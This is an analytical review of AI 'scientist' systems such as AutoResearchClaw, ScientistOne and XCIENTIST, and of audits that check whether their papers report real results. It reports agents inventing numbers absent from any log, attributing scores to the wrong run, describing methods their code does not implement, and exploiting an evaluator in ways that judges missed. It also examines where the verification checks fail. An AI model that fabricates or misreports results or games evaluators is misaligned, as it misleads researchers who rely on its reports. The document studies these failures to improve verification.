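Liu and colleagues describe a case in which the measurements were real but useless. The system was comparing eight methods of cross-validation, which estimates how well a model will do on new data by repeatedly training it on part of the available data and testing it on the rest. Working without human help, the system reported zero bias and zero variance for all eight. A checker flagged the identical results, but the run continued. The numerical check then accepted the zeros because the experiment had logged them. The resulting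 paper had no basis for ranking the methods and scored 4.0 out of 10.

In another run on the same topic, scripted guidance standing in for a human expert told the system to verify that the methods gave different results. The system compared nine methods, found differences between them and produced a paper that scored 8.0. The guidance also covered several other stages, so this run doesn't show how much that one instruction helped. Still, the failed run suggests that stopping for human review when every condition has the same score would be an easy improvement. Automatic rejection would go too far, because identical scores are occasionally a real finding.

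### What happened without verification

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the system by removing them one or two at a time. Each version made three attempts at each of ten topics without human help. The researchers kept the best-scoring attempt for each topic and inspected it by hand for fabricated values. A score of at least 5 out of 10 counted as acceptance.

| Version | Papers completed | Mean score | Accepted | Fabrication found |
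|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 | 5.62 | 3 | No |
| Without verification | 10 | 5.48 | 5 | Yes |
| Without debate among agents | 10 | 4.25 | 1 | No |
| Without repair of failed experiments | 6 | 4.83 | 1 | No |
| Without lessons from earlier runs | 9 | 5.14 | 2 | No |
| Without debate or repair | 4 | 3.47 | 0 | No |

Three of the five accepted papers from the version without verification contained values that appeared in no measurement record. The researchers found no fabrication in the 39 papers completed by the five versions with verification. This is much better evidence than The AI Scientist or Jr. AI Scientist offers for its instructions against invented results.

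However, this ablation doesn't isolate the effect of the registry check. Liu and colleagues describe it as removing the verified registry, which also supplies the prebuilt tables. The writer may have invented values because it lacked those tables, because no program checked its draft, or both. Testing a version that kept the tables but skipped the final check would help separate the two causes.

Choosing the best of three attempts may also have made fabrication look more common than it would be in a single run, because invented results can raise a paper's score, as they did in Jr. AI Scientist. As Liu and colleagues report it, the inspection covered only values absent from every record, so a real score under the wrong label would not count.

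The acceptance rate was lower with verification, but excluding the three papers that contained fabricated values, the version without verification had two accepted papers, one fewer than the full system. The results therefore don't clearly support Liu and colleagues' view that the lower rate is a tradeoff for scientific integrity.

The AutoResearchClaw paper also credits the registry, along with the debate among agents, for the system's advantage over AI Scientist-v2 in analysing results. Without human help, AutoResearchClaw scored 0.442 on this part of the paper's benchmark, compared with 0.261 for AI Scientist-v2. The two systems differ in so many ways that this comparison is weak evidence of the registry's effect.

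### Why seven scores did not reproduce

Meng and colleagues audited version 0.4.0, from April 2026. The *AutoResearchClaw* entry in an online catalogue of research systems lists the registry as a feature of version 0.4.0 and later, so the audited system probably had it. Meng and colleagues don't report whether the registry check rejected any drafts.

This system needed far less adaptation than AI Scientist-v2. Meng and colleagues made two small changes to the source code and allowed 20 rounds of improvement instead of the usual three. Seven of the 12 papers failed the score check, the same number as for AI Scientist-v2, but the auditors give different reasons:

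- **Missing files.** AutoResearchClaw planned programs with several files, while the benchmark expected one. Five of the 15 submitted programs needed helper modules that were absent from the submission. They crashed, and the evaluator gave them a fallback score.
- **A different evaluator.** For Cloudcast, AutoResearchClaw used an evaluator with a patch that the standard version lacks. The same program therefore scored differently on the two.
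- **Random variation.** Scores for transaction scheduling varied by 2–3% between runs, because the scheduling used random choices without a fixed seed.

None of these causes involves an invented number. In each case, the registry could have recorded the original score correctly and the writer copied it correctly. For someone else to reproduce a result, the system would also need to save the complete program, the evaluator version and the random seed.

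The audit's more detailed descriptions include four of the papers:

| Task | Score in the paper | Score in the new run | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging database tables | 1,538,006.69 | None, the program failed | An internal measure, on a task scored from 0 to 1 |
| Arranging database tables | 0.0 | Not given | The paper itself blames a failed connection to the evaluator |
| Transaction scheduling | 3,311 | 3,214 | Consistent with random variation |
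| Prism | 12.74 | 26.24 | Not given |

The system did calculate the score of 1,538,006.69, although it looks obviously invented. It is the sum of squared lengths of text that a language model could reuse between table rows. The paper compared it with a baseline of 1,537,927.99 on the same measure, a gain of about 0.005%. A registry of executed values would rightly contain both numbers. A program would need the official metric's name and permitted range to catch the error, and could then reject any headline score above 1.

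The Prism paper's score is the hardest to explain. The paper reported 12.74, but its submitted program ran and scored about twice that, so missing modules are an unlikely cause. The evaluator patch and the random variation affected other tasks. The auditors classify the case as a mismatch in values but don't trace 12.74 to a run. It could be a real score from another condition, an average that included failed tests, or an invented number. Only an invented number would clearly mean that the registry check had failed or hadn't run.

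### Correct scores attached to the wrong algorithm

The audit's other main finding is that only 3 of the 15 AutoResearchClaw papers described the method that their code implemented, the lowest share among the five systems. Language models decided this by majority vote after comparing each paper's method section with its submitted code.

One paper on transaction scheduling describes an algorithm called STAR that detects conflicts with a compact binary code, estimates costs with a fast approximation and spaces out the transactions most likely to conflict. The submitted program instead tracks conflicts with ordinary Python sets, runs the full simulator every time and groups transactions that mainly read data. The paper's reported score, 3,311 in the table, was within about 3% of the score in the new run, so the number was roughly right even though the paper misdescribes the method that produced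 it.

Meng and colleagues attribute such errors to the separation between coding and writing. The system creates and refines its code in stages 10 to 13 and writes the paper in stages 16 to 23. The writer receives information about the experiments but not the program's logic, so it makes up a method that fits the names and scores. A similar gap produced invented numbers in earlier systems, but here the missing information is the algorithm.

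The registry can't catch a false description that contains no numbers. Such a description can also make a paper misleading even when every number matches its condition. One Prism paper presents "GRASP Without Symbiosis" as its final method and the version with symbiosis as a rejected variant, but the submitted program uses symbiosis. If the writer reports the correct score for "Without Symbiosis", the number matches its condition and passes the check, but the paper still recommends a different method from the one submitted. It's unclear from the audit whether this is also the paper that reported 12.74, though a reversal like this could produce such a gap.

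The 3 in 15 figure probably overstates how often the writer was to blame. In an appendix, the auditors name the missing helper modules as the main cause of failures in both the score check and the comparison of methods with code. If a described component was in a missing file, the writer would appear to have made it up. People also checked only a sample of the models' judgments. The STAR paper is stronger evidence than the overall count because its program visibly does something other than what the paper describes.

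The auditors also describe some code as deceptive because a hidden setting switches between several algorithms while the paper presents only one. That may be too harsh, since researchers often use such a setting to run a method and its ablations from the same program. The fault may be only that the writer didn't mention the setting.

A simple improvement would be to give the writer the final code, as Jr. AI Scientist does for its method section, and then check the description against it. Meng and Pfister (2026), in *Science One Framework*, go further and argue that a system should record the evidence for each claim while writing it. They require every claim to have a chain of evidence that supports that particular claim. AutoResearchClaw's registry applies a version of this to numbers but not to descriptions of methods. The auditors developed a competing system, ScientistOne, which had the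 best results in their audit, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

### Claw AI Lab's similar complaint

*Claw AI Lab* (2026) presents another competing system and uses AutoResearchClaw as its baseline. It describes a common failure of autonomous research, in which result tables don't faithfully reflect what the experiments produced. It makes this criticism of the field in general and gives no example from AutoResearchClaw.

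Its remedy resembles the guards AutoResearchClaw applies before writing. A read-only controller records metrics, enforces time limits and detects invalid values such as zero divided by zero. Other checks look for fake metrics, placeholder code and mock implementations. The description doesn't mention a program that compares the numbers in the finished paper with the recorded results.

The evaluation doesn't test the complaint either, because none of its criteria compare a table with the output of the experiment behind it. ChatGPT and Gemini scored papers from both systems on four topics, using criteria such as clarity, novelty and support from citations. Claw AI Lab scored higher by an average of 15.5 to 16.5 points out of 100 on the three research topics and by 5 points on the fourth, which asked them to reproduce an existing study.

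## ScientistOne: evidence tags checked before and after the prose is written

In AutoResearchClaw, a program has to work out which experiment each number in a finished draft describes. In ScientistOne, which Google presented in May 2026, the writing model instead attaches an evidence tag to each claim it plans to make, naming the log line or file that supports it, before it writes any prose. Programs check these tags both before and after a model turns the claims into a paper.

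Meng and colleagues built ScientistOne alongside the audit that traced the errors of AI Scientist-v2 and AutoResearchClaw. In that audit, the headline score reproduced in all 12 eligible ScientistOne papers. The evidence for the tags themselves is weaker, because the program that compares a number with its log line accepts an error of up to 5%, which is larger than the difference between many competing methods.

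### What counts as evidence

ScientistOne follows a standard that Meng and colleagues call Chain-of-Evidence. Every claim must trace through recorded steps to a source, and the kind of source depends on the claim:

- **A citation** needs a real publication whose content fits the description.
- **A number** needs a recorded output, such as a line in an execution log.
- **A description of the method** needs the code that implements it.
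- **A conclusion** needs supported numbers or method descriptions, and reasoning that a reader can check.

Meng and Pfister, who call the system the Science One Framework, divide the standard into completeness, meaning that every claim has a recorded chain, and correctness, meaning that the chain supports the claim. A program can test completeness fairly easily by looking for claims without tags. Correctness is harder to test because a tag can point to a real log line from the wrong run.

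### Five steps from results to draft

Before writing, ScientistOne reads up to 100 papers on the topic and tries out solutions in parallel. It selects the highest-scoring solution that it hasn't flagged for breaking the task's rules, and runs ablations on it. The writing stage receives a research brief, the experimental log, the evaluator's scores, the solution's code and the abstracts of key papers. It then takes five steps:

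1. **Conceive.** In a single call, a model reads all of this material and writes an outline of the paper's argument. It tags every factual claim with a log line, an entry in a score file, a citation key or an ablation result.
2. **Ground.** A program checks the outline. The reported score must match the best run's score, and every file named in a tag must exist. The program labels a baseline "verified" if it can trace the baseline to the research brief, and "estimated" otherwise. It also calculates the share of claims that have support.
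3. **Critic.** A model looks for problems that fixed rules can't detect, such as contradictions, overclaims, missing comparisons and unfair baselines.
4. **Resolve.** A model rewrites the outline to fix the problems from both checks, dropping or softening unsupported claims. The system repeats Ground, Critic and Resolve for up to two rounds. If the share of supported claims stays below a set threshold, the run stops without producing a paper.
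5. **Compose.** Models write the paper one section at a time from the outline, the verified numbers and the named baselines. They tag each sentence that contains a number or a citation as they write it.

Ground's check of the reported score would catch the Prism error in AI Scientist-v2, where the writer took its headline result from an ablation. The program already has a record of which run won, so it would compare the reported 25.39 with the selected solution's 22.79 and flag the mismatch, whatever tag the model had chosen. This protection covers only the headline score, and for most other numbers the check depends on the model having tagged the right line.

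### How a grounded draft can still drift

The paper can contain errors even when the outline is correct, because Compose generates new sentences. A model that rephrases "84.3% on dataset A" might write "over 85%", or drop the dataset's name and imply that the result holds more widely. Meng and colleagues mention that unsupported claims can enter at this point through paraphrasing, rounding and misattributed citations.

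A Claim Verifier therefore checks the composed draft. A program looks for each number in the tagged log line and the three lines on either side of it, allowing for differences in units, such as 0.843 in the log and 84.3% in the text. A model judges whether each cited paper's abstract supports the sentence that cites it. For descriptions of the method, the verifier looks for substantial overlap in wording with the tagged part of the log. This last check is weaker than the Chain-of-Evidence standard, which requires a link to the code.

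The verifier drops claims that have malformed tags or that the writer marked as unsourced. A model then rewrites or removes the other flagged sentences and strips all the tags. Only a draft with no remaining blocking violations becomes the final version. However, Meng and colleagues describe rewriting and tag removal as one pass, and don't say whether the verifier checks the new sentences before the tags are removed. If it doesn't, this last rewrite could introduce the same kind of drift.

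Removing the tags also prevents readers from using them, whereas in data-to-paper a reader can click on a number and follow it to the code. In CrossAudit, the system Dong tested, a model also names its evidence and a program verifies it, but CrossAudit keeps a receipt. Someone who doesn't trust the operator can recompute the receipt from the recorded evidence.

### One sentence from the log to the paper

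Suppose ScientistOne had run the earlier example, in which the new method averaged 84.3% and the baseline scored 82.1%. The log might contain these lines:

```
212  new method, dataset A, mean of 3 runs: 0.843
213  new method, dataset A, standard deviation: 0.004
214  baseline, dataset A, 1 run: 0.821
```

The headline result would reach the paper as follows:

1. Conceive writes "The new method reaches 84.3% on dataset A" in the outline, with the tag `{source: "experimental_log.md:212"}`.
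2. Ground confirms that the log exists and that 84.3 matches the best run's score.
3. Compose rephrases the claim as "Our method attains an accuracy of 84.3% on dataset A" and tags line 212 again.
4. The Claim Verifier extracts 84.3, converts 0.843 on line 212 to a percentage and accepts the sentence.
5. The final pass strips the tag.

Suppose Compose mixes up the two methods and writes "Our method attains an accuracy of 82.1% on dataset A", still with the tag for line 212. Ground can't catch this error because it has already finished. The Claim Verifier would accept the sentence, since 82.1 is only 2.6% below 84.3.

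With a tolerance of 5%, the check accepts any accuracy from 80.1 to 88.5 for the new method, whose real accuracy is 84.3. The invented 85.6 from the earlier example would therefore pass. A writer could also report 88.5 and claim a gain of 6.4 points over the baseline, almost three times the real gain of 2.2. Requiring an exact match would still let a writer report the baseline's score as the new method's, because that score is on line 214, within the three-line window around line 212.

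Comparing numbers at their stated precision, as Zhang does, would narrow this range. Logging the gain itself would also help. A 5% tolerance around 2.2 points covers only about 2.1 to 2.3, so the false gain of 6.4 would fail the check.

Errors of a few percent do occur. Meng and colleagues confirmed 22 errors in headline scores across the four competing systems. In 13 of these, the paper and the new run used the same measure but gave different values. Nine of the 13 differences were within 5%, and Meng and colleagues report that the paper's score was consistently the better one in these cases. A check with a 5% tolerance would miss these differences even if it compared each number with the right score.

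### What 627 matches can establish

Meng and colleagues report that the verifier found 639 numerical claims in 15 ScientistOne papers, about 43 per paper, and that 627 (98.1%) matched their tagged log lines within 5%. Most of the 12 failures were mistakes in extracting the numbers. For example, the verifier treated the "80GB" in the name of a graphics processor as an experimental result, and read the subscript in S<sub>k−1</sub> as −1. After inspecting the failures by hand, the researchers judged that at most two to four were real mismatches, and estimated a corrected match rate of about 99%.

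This is good evidence that a pipeline can tag the numbers in a full-length paper, but much weaker evidence that the numbers are correct. The high pass rate is unsurprising because the Claim Verifier had already checked the drafts, and a model had rewritten or removed the sentences that failed. Meng and colleagues inspected the 12 failures but don't report inspecting any of the 627 matches, which would include any baseline score wrongly attributed to the new method.

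*Beyond fabrication* describes a stricter checker that tests whether the words around a number identify the right result. It also compares each claim with decoys with nearby values. If 82.1 and 85.6 would match the log line as well as 84.3 does, the match is poor evidence that 84.3 is right.

It is also unclear how the log is produced. Meng and Pfister write that the system compiles the evaluator's raw outputs into a read-only record, but the technical appendix by Meng and colleagues describes an experimental log that the agent maintains while it develops the solution. If a model typed the tagged line, a match shows only that the paper agrees with the model's notes, which was the weakness of version 1 of The AI Scientist.

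### The audit of 75 papers

Meng and colleagues compared ScientistOne with AI Scientist-v2, AutoResearchClaw, DeepScientist (a single agent with separate skills for coding and writing) and AI-Researcher (a team of agents that survey the literature, write code and draft the paper). These four systems don't produce evidence tags, so the comparison used an audit that needs only the paper, its code and its bibliography. Each of the five systems used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write three papers on each of five computer systems tasks.

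The audit has four checks:

- **Scores.** A model extracts the headline score from the paper, and the auditors run the submitted code on the task's official evaluator five times. The paper's score may differ from the average by 1%, or by three standard deviations if that is more.
- **Task rules.** Five model judges read the code and decide by majority whether it breaks the rules, for instance by hardcoding answers.
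- **References.** A program looks up each bibliography entry in scholarly databases, and a model helps to resolve near matches.
- **Method.** Model judges compare the paper's method section with the code. They accept simplifications but not a fundamentally different algorithm.

People reviewed every failure on the first three checks and a sample of the judgments about methods. They didn't systematically look for errors that the checks missed. The score check leaves out each system's three papers on EPLB, a task whose score includes running time.

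| System | Scores reproduced | Papers breaking task rules | References not found | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 (not comparable) | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 (not comparable) |
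| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |

The audit's score check is stricter than ScientistOne's own check of numbers. With a 1% tolerance, it would accept scores from about 83.5 to 85.1 for the method in the example and reject the baseline's 82.1. ScientistOne's perfect result is therefore probably due more to Ground, which ties the headline score to the best run, than to the looser check of tagged log lines.

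Twelve papers are also a small sample. If the papers were independent, a system that reproduced its scores 78% of the time would pass all 12 checks about once in 20 attempts. Papers on the same task are not independent, so 12 passes are even weaker evidence than that suggests. DeepScientist passed 11 of 12 without evidence tags, so a system can report a reproducible headline score without them. Its one failure was a paper on Cloudcast that presented cost as a measure to maximise, which made the baseline's cost of 1035.1 look like the best result when it was the worst.

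Tags may matter more for the many other numbers in a paper, but the audit didn't check those. It did check references, and DeepScientist had the worst result, with about a fifth of its references nonexistent. The agent was prompted to retrieve references from scholarly databases and had the tools to do so, but it didn't use them in any of the 15 runs. ScientistOne instead builds its bibliography from database records.

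### Why the audit can't isolate the effect of the tags

Meng and colleagues designed the audit, chose the tasks and adapted the competing systems to them. They gave the competitors generous time limits and acknowledge that the original developers might have gotten better results. AI Scientist-v2 can't be compared on task rules and methods because its submitted code included tuning and experiment scripts along with the solution.

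No version of ScientistOne ran without its writing checks. It differs from AutoResearchClaw in how it reads the literature, searches for solutions, selects the best run and writes the paper. Its writer also receives the solution's code, which AutoResearchClaw's writer did not. That alone could explain much of the difference between 14 and 3 accurate method descriptions. To measure the effect of the checks, a researcher would need to generate papers from the same results with and without the tags, Ground and the Claim Verifier.

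The figure of 14 in 15 also seems to depend on the version of the study. The abstract of *Scientist One* on Google's publication page describes an audit of 60 papers from four systems. In that audit, ScientistOne's method descriptions matched the code in only 7 of 15 papers, and no competitor had more than 2 matches. The abstract doesn't mention the larger audit, in which every competitor had at least 3 matching papers. Because the competitors' results also differ, the change probably isn't due only to improvements in ScientistOne. The judging or the competing papers may have changed too.

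ScientistOne's zero for broken task rules is too favourable. One of its papers concerned arranging a database table so that a language model could reuse more text between rows. The paper's code permuted the columns in a way that raised the score and went undetected by the evaluator. Only one of the five judges flagged the code, so the paper counted as clean. A DeepScientist paper with the same exploit also counted as clean, although two judges flagged it. Meng and colleagues disclose both cases. The ScientistOne paper also passed the score check, since an exploit can produce the same score every time. An evidence tag would correctly lead to that score without showing how the code produced it.

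Outside researchers can examine the 21 ScientistOne papers and their solution code, which Meng and colleagues have posted on the project site. But an online catalogue lists the code of ScientistOne itself as not released. To replicate the 98.1% result, outsiders would also need the logs and the tagged drafts. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, found a similar lack of outside testing for novelty checks. Of the systems it covered, 38% were reported to check whether their ideas were new, but no independent evidence was reported that these checks were reliable.

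### An algorithm that wasn't in the code

The ScientistOne paper that failed the method check was about Cloudcast. According to the audit, the paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" with "LLM-guided evolutionary search". The submitted code was a deterministic routing procedure that never called a language model.

ScientistOne had used language models to search for this procedure, so the writer may have confused the search with the algorithm it found. The verifier could have missed the mistake because it compares method descriptions with the log, which may have contained a similar description of the search. Meng and colleagues write that a "method-code cross-check" catches nearly all such errors, but they don't report how many it caught, and their appendix describes only the comparison with the log.

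Their accounts also conflict about which system produced the phrase "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver." The main text attributes it to ScientistOne, while the appendix attributes it to a Cloudcast paper by AI-Researcher. Meng and Pfister also present it as an example from the competing systems. Both systems used the same model on the same task, so both could have produced the phrase. If only one did, someone attributed it to the wrong system.

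The verifier also has trouble with vague praise, which contains no number to check. ScholarPeer, an automated reviewer that Meng and colleagues used to rate the papers, accepted 6 of ScientistOne's 15 papers, compared with 2 for AI-Researcher, the next best. But the three ScientistOne papers on EPLB scored 1, 3 and 8 out of 10. Meng and colleagues attribute such differences to exaggerated claims in the rejected papers, such as "near-optimal".

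### Writing first and auditing afterwards

*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) presents XCIENTIST, which writes, audits and repairs its reports in a loop. A model first writes a technical report from the code, results and literature. An auditing model then searches the project files to verify function names, settings and experimental values. It scores the report out of 100 and lists the problems, and a model repairs those it can confirm. The loop ends when the score exceeds 90 or after three rounds.

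This differs from ScientistOne's approach in two ways. The writer doesn't have to tag claims with evidence, so the auditor has to find it. The loop also stops based on an overall score, which includes qualities such as engineering depth, so a report could score above 90 with a false number still in it. The instructions are to fix every confirmed critical error, but the loop ends after three rounds even if the score is still below 90. Wang and colleagues state that the score doesn't guarantee that every claim is correct.

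In ScientistOne's worked example, the audit compared a report on a memory system for AI agents with the experimental data. The report said a measure of answer quality had risen from 0.306 to 0.391 and the system used 64.2% fewer tokens, the units of text a language model processes. Both statements matched the data. The researchers credited the gain only to the complete system because comparable ablations weren't available for every component.

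Wang and colleagues also audited claims from XCIENTIST and three other systems on three research tasks. The comparison doesn't include ScientistOne. Adding up their counts for claims about experimental results gives the following totals:

| System | Claims | Confirmed mismatches | Unverifiable claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 137 | 1 | 7 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 59 | 4 | 11 |
| EvoScientist | 56 | 0 | 18 |
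| InternAgent-1.5 | 56 | 2 | 23 |

XCIENTIST's main advantage is that auditors could more often reach a decision from its records. Confirmed mismatches were rare in every system, and EvoScientist had none. A later review used more evidence to check all the initially unverifiable records, including those about literature and code, and found mismatches in 1 of 26 from XCIENTIST and 34 of 172 from the other systems. Missing records can therefore hide real errors, though people who reviewed 20 of the audit's decisions kept only 14 of the original labels.

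Like Meng and colleagues, Wang and colleagues didn't test their system with individual parts removed, so the audit doesn't show how much the repair loop contributed. The claims also differed between systems, and some are harder to verify than others.

Two of the mismatches would be hard to catch using a check with a 5% tolerance. An XCIENTIST claim about traffic forecasting gave error reductions of 1.06–1.75%, but the data gave 1.05–1.76%. This difference didn't affect the conclusion. The more serious mismatch was an AI Scientist-v2 claim that a training technique slightly helped on one task and hurt on two others, when the results showed the reverse. On the first task, the error was 0.852 with the technique and 0.850 without it. These values differ by about 0.2%, so the check would accept either one in place of the other.

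## The Into the Unknown papers: real numbers attached to the wrong result

Each of the nine AI agents tested in *Into the Unknown* wrote its own experiment code, ran it and wrote the paper in the same workspace, where it could open any result file at any time. Its instructions also required every number in the paper to trace to an entry in the logs. Lack of access to the results therefore doesn't explain the misreported numbers in these papers, though it might explain the false numbers from version 1 of The AI Scientist, which wrote its papers from notes.

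Even so, 85 of the 135 papers reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. *Beyond fabrication*, an October 2026 reanalysis by Mosab Alfaqeeh and colleagues, examined individual numbers in a sample of these papers. Most of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files, but as the value of something else. Access to the results therefore did not stop most of these agents from reporting wrong numbers, although the evidence is weaker on how many numbers they misattributed and how many they invented.

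### Fifteen open problems and an integrity check

Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, supplied the benchmark's 15 tasks. Each task is a follow-up to a published or forthcoming paper by one of these scientists, who also set the conditions that a good follow-up must meet. One task is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its result fails. The agent received the original paper with its code and data, and had to submit a new paper with its own code and logs. It had no time limit, and the researchers could relaunch it up to five times to improve its work.

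OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra then judged each submission by inspecting its files and answering a list of integrity questions, such as whether the method in the paper matches the code. It did this four times, and a submission passed a question if at least three of the four answers were favourable. A submission had to pass every question to pass the integrity check.

Only 21 of the 135 papers passed the integrity check. GPT-6-Astra itself wrote 11 of them, GPT-5.6-Sol wrote 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 4. None of the 135 met all the scientists' conditions. Among the 114 that failed the integrity check, the judge found 90 whose text didn't match the code, 85 with numbers that contradicted the evidence and 68 that claimed work the agent hadn't done. It found only two that presented hard-coded values as computed results.

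Some of the discrepancies the judge describes are small, and the paper is still close to what the agent did. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite one paper that reports 400 rounds of training where the logs record 320, and another that reports ten seeds where the agent ran nine.

The judge found contradictory numbers in none of GPT-6-Astra's 15 papers, 3 of GPT-5.6-Sol's and 5 of Claude Opus 5.5's, but in 11 to 14 of the papers by each of the other six agents. For the strongest agent, access to the files and a rule about tracing numbers may have been enough to prevent these contradictions.

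That agent and the judge were the same model, which is a reason for caution. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the submissions again. It passed 12 of them, while the original judge had passed 6, so the pass rate depends heavily on the judge. Both judges found the fewest faults in the papers by OpenAI's agents, though this second sample was small.

### Tracing 256 numbers by hand

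The judge asked only two or three questions per submission about whether numbers could be traced, so its verdicts cover a small part of each paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. For each number, an annotator read the surrounding text and the three best-matching entries from the result files, and could open other files as well. The labels were:

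- **Traceable**, for 158 numbers. A result file gives this value for the quantity that the paper describes.
- **Wrong source**, for 47. The value occurs only for a different experiment, metric, run, dataset or statistic.
- **Not found**, for 6. No entry in the available files supports the value.
- **Not a claim**, for 45. The number is a setting or an extraction error.

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) had the wrong source. The sample deliberately included many numbers that an automatic checker had already approved, and weighting to correct for this lowers the share to 81%. The weighted results also imply that roughly a quarter to a third of the results reported in the sampled papers lacked proper support.

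The wrong-source numbers fell into a few recurring patterns:

| Error | Number in the paper | Where the value occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | 0.045, the error of the proposed method | The standard deviation for a different ablation run |
| Wrong model | 0.9992, the fidelity of the proposed method | The baseline's run |
| Wrong aggregation | A mean over three seeds | The result of a single seed |
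| Wrong condition | 0.144, the error of a control with raw inputs | The result of a different version of the method |
| Unrelated line | 1.57, the factor by which a quantum circuit grows | A log line giving a time of 1.57 seconds |
| Setting | 0.1000, a result of the method | A value in a training configuration |

The Prism paper by AI Scientist-v2 would belong in this table, since it reported an ablation's score as the selected program's score. The summaries may have made that error easier to make, but these agents made the same kind of error even though they had access to all their files.

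Alfaqeeh and colleagues rightly decline to call any of the six numbers that nobody could find fabricated. Some were quoted from earlier literature, and others appear to be quantities that the agent calculated while writing and never saved.

But the wrong-source label has a similar weakness, which they discuss less. It records where a value occurs, which may not be where the agent got it. The fidelity of 0.9992 looks like a genuine mix-up, because the baseline's run measured the same quantity. It seems much less likely that an agent took 1.57, its figure for the growth of a quantum circuit, from a line about running time. The agent may instead have calculated the number without saving it, or made it up, and the timing line may match by coincidence.

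Such coincidences are common because the files contain so many numbers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues shifted numbers from the papers by a few units in the last decimal place, 87% of the altered values occurred somewhere in the files. Even without large data tables, 72% did. An invented number would therefore usually have a match too, and an annotator could easily have labeled it wrong-source.

They report that only a few of the 47 matched an unrelated line, so misattribution was probably common. Even so, the 81% figure is more likely too high than too low. The benchmark's developers have released full session records for some agents, and these could settle individual cases by showing which files an agent had read before it wrote the number.

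The labels seem fairly reliable. Two annotators, both from the research team, agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers they both labelled, although the first had by then revised four labels that broke the written rules. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, 15 labels stayed the same and the other five moved towards "wrong source".

### How the checker traces a number

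Alfaqeeh and colleagues also built a program that attempts the same task without a language model. It collects every number in the paper that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, skipping those with only one significant digit. It then searches the agent's logs and data files but ignores its notes, code and drafts, so a score the agent only wrote down in a note doesn't count as evidence. Each number goes through three tests.

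**Value matching.** The program looks for entries that equal the paper's number when rounded to the same precision. For a percentage, it also accepts the equivalent proportion, so 0.0804 matches 8.04%.

**Context score.** The program compares the words around the number with the words that label the matching entry, such as the names of the file and the field. If C is the set of words around the number and E is the set of words that label the entry, the score is

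|C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

The numerator counts the words both sets share. The denominator grows with the number of words in either set, so a long, generic label doesn't score well just because it contains a few common words. If several entries match the value, the highest score counts.

The program repeats the search with ten decoys, which are nearby values that the paper doesn't report. For a number with four decimal places, the decoys lie 0.0002, 0.0004, 0.0006, 0.0008 and 0.0010 above and below it. If a decoy scores as well as the real number, the real number's match could easily be a coincidence.

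The program certifies a number only if its context score is at least 0.12 and all ten decoys score lower. Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed these limits before they labelled any numbers.

Two cases from the sample show the difference between finding a value and identifying what it measures. One paper states that the "half-chain entropy", a measure used in quantum physics, rises to 0.8749 bits. Two entries match this value. The better match, labelled `half_chain_entropy_bits` with a value of 0.87487, has a context score of 0.38. None of the decoys, which range from 0.8739 to 0.8759, scores as high, so the program certifies the number. The annotator also found it traceable.

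Another paper gives 0.1000 as the result of a method that works on raw sensor data. This value occurs 24 times in the agent's files, so value matching accepts it. But the best context score for any of those entries is only 0.11, and that entry is a setting in a training configuration. The program therefore does not certify the value, and the annotator also concluded that it came from the wrong source. One more shared word could have led the program to certify it.

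### Where the checker can go wrong

A number can get through with the wrong label. In the earlier example, the new method averages 84.3% and the baseline scores 82.1%. Suppose a draft reports 82.1% as the new method's accuracy. The text around the number has 16 words that count, including "new", "dataset", "test" and "accuracy". The only matching entry is labeled "baseline dataset test accuracy". Three of those four words occur in the text, so the entry's score is 3 / (√17 × √16), or 0.18.

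That is above 0.12. None of the decoys between 81.1 and 83.1 matches any entry, so the program certifies a misattributed number. The entry names the wrong method, but the formula treats "baseline" as just one more unmatched word.

The program can also fail to certify a correct number. If the draft reports 84.3% for the new method, two of the decoys are 83.9 and 84.7, which are also the scores of two individual seeds. If the file labels the seeds and the mean with the same words, these decoys score as well as 84.3, so 84.3 fails the test. Labelling one entry "mean" and the others "seed" could prevent this, provided the draft also used the word "mean".

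A stricter program could reverse the order, first finding the entry whose label best fits the sentence and then comparing the numbers. In the first case, it would find the new method's entry, compare its value, 84.3, with the draft's 82.1, and report an error.

### Which numbers each test accepts

The table compares several tests against the annotators' labels on the same 211 results, which exclude settings and extraction errors. The last column gives the share of altered values, all deliberately wrong, that each test accepts.

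| Test | Traceable numbers accepted, of 158 | Unsupported numbers accepted, of 53 | Altered values accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value occurs anywhere | 158 | 50 | 87.4% |
| Context score without decoys | 95 | 8 | 18.9% |
| Context score and decoys | 78 | 7 | 1.3% |
| Language model | About 150 | 19 | Not tested |

Value matching accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers in the two parts of the sample that Alfaqeeh and colleagues used for testing. Finding all of a paper's numbers in the result files therefore establishes very little, at least when the files are as large as these.

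The context score accounts for most of the reduction in misattribution. The decoy test hardly improves on it for the labelled numbers and rejects some correct ones. However, it cuts the share of altered values accepted from 18.9% to 1.3% (last column), which would matter for a writer that often invented numbers.

The complete checker certified 85 of the 211 results, and 78 of those (92%) were traceable. On the papers the researchers had set aside for a final test, 27 of the 29 certified results were traceable. So a certificate is good evidence that a recorded result supports the number, but not that the experiment was sound.

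The absence of a certificate is poor evidence of an error. When the sample is weighted to represent all results, the checker certifies only about a third of the traceable ones. An estimated 57% of uncertified results were traceable in the final test, and 72% in the earlier sample. The checker often missed traceable results because the sentence contained several numbers, and many of its words described other results. In other cases, a log line with a vague label scored better than the right entry. Automatically deleting uncertified numbers would remove more correct results than false ones.

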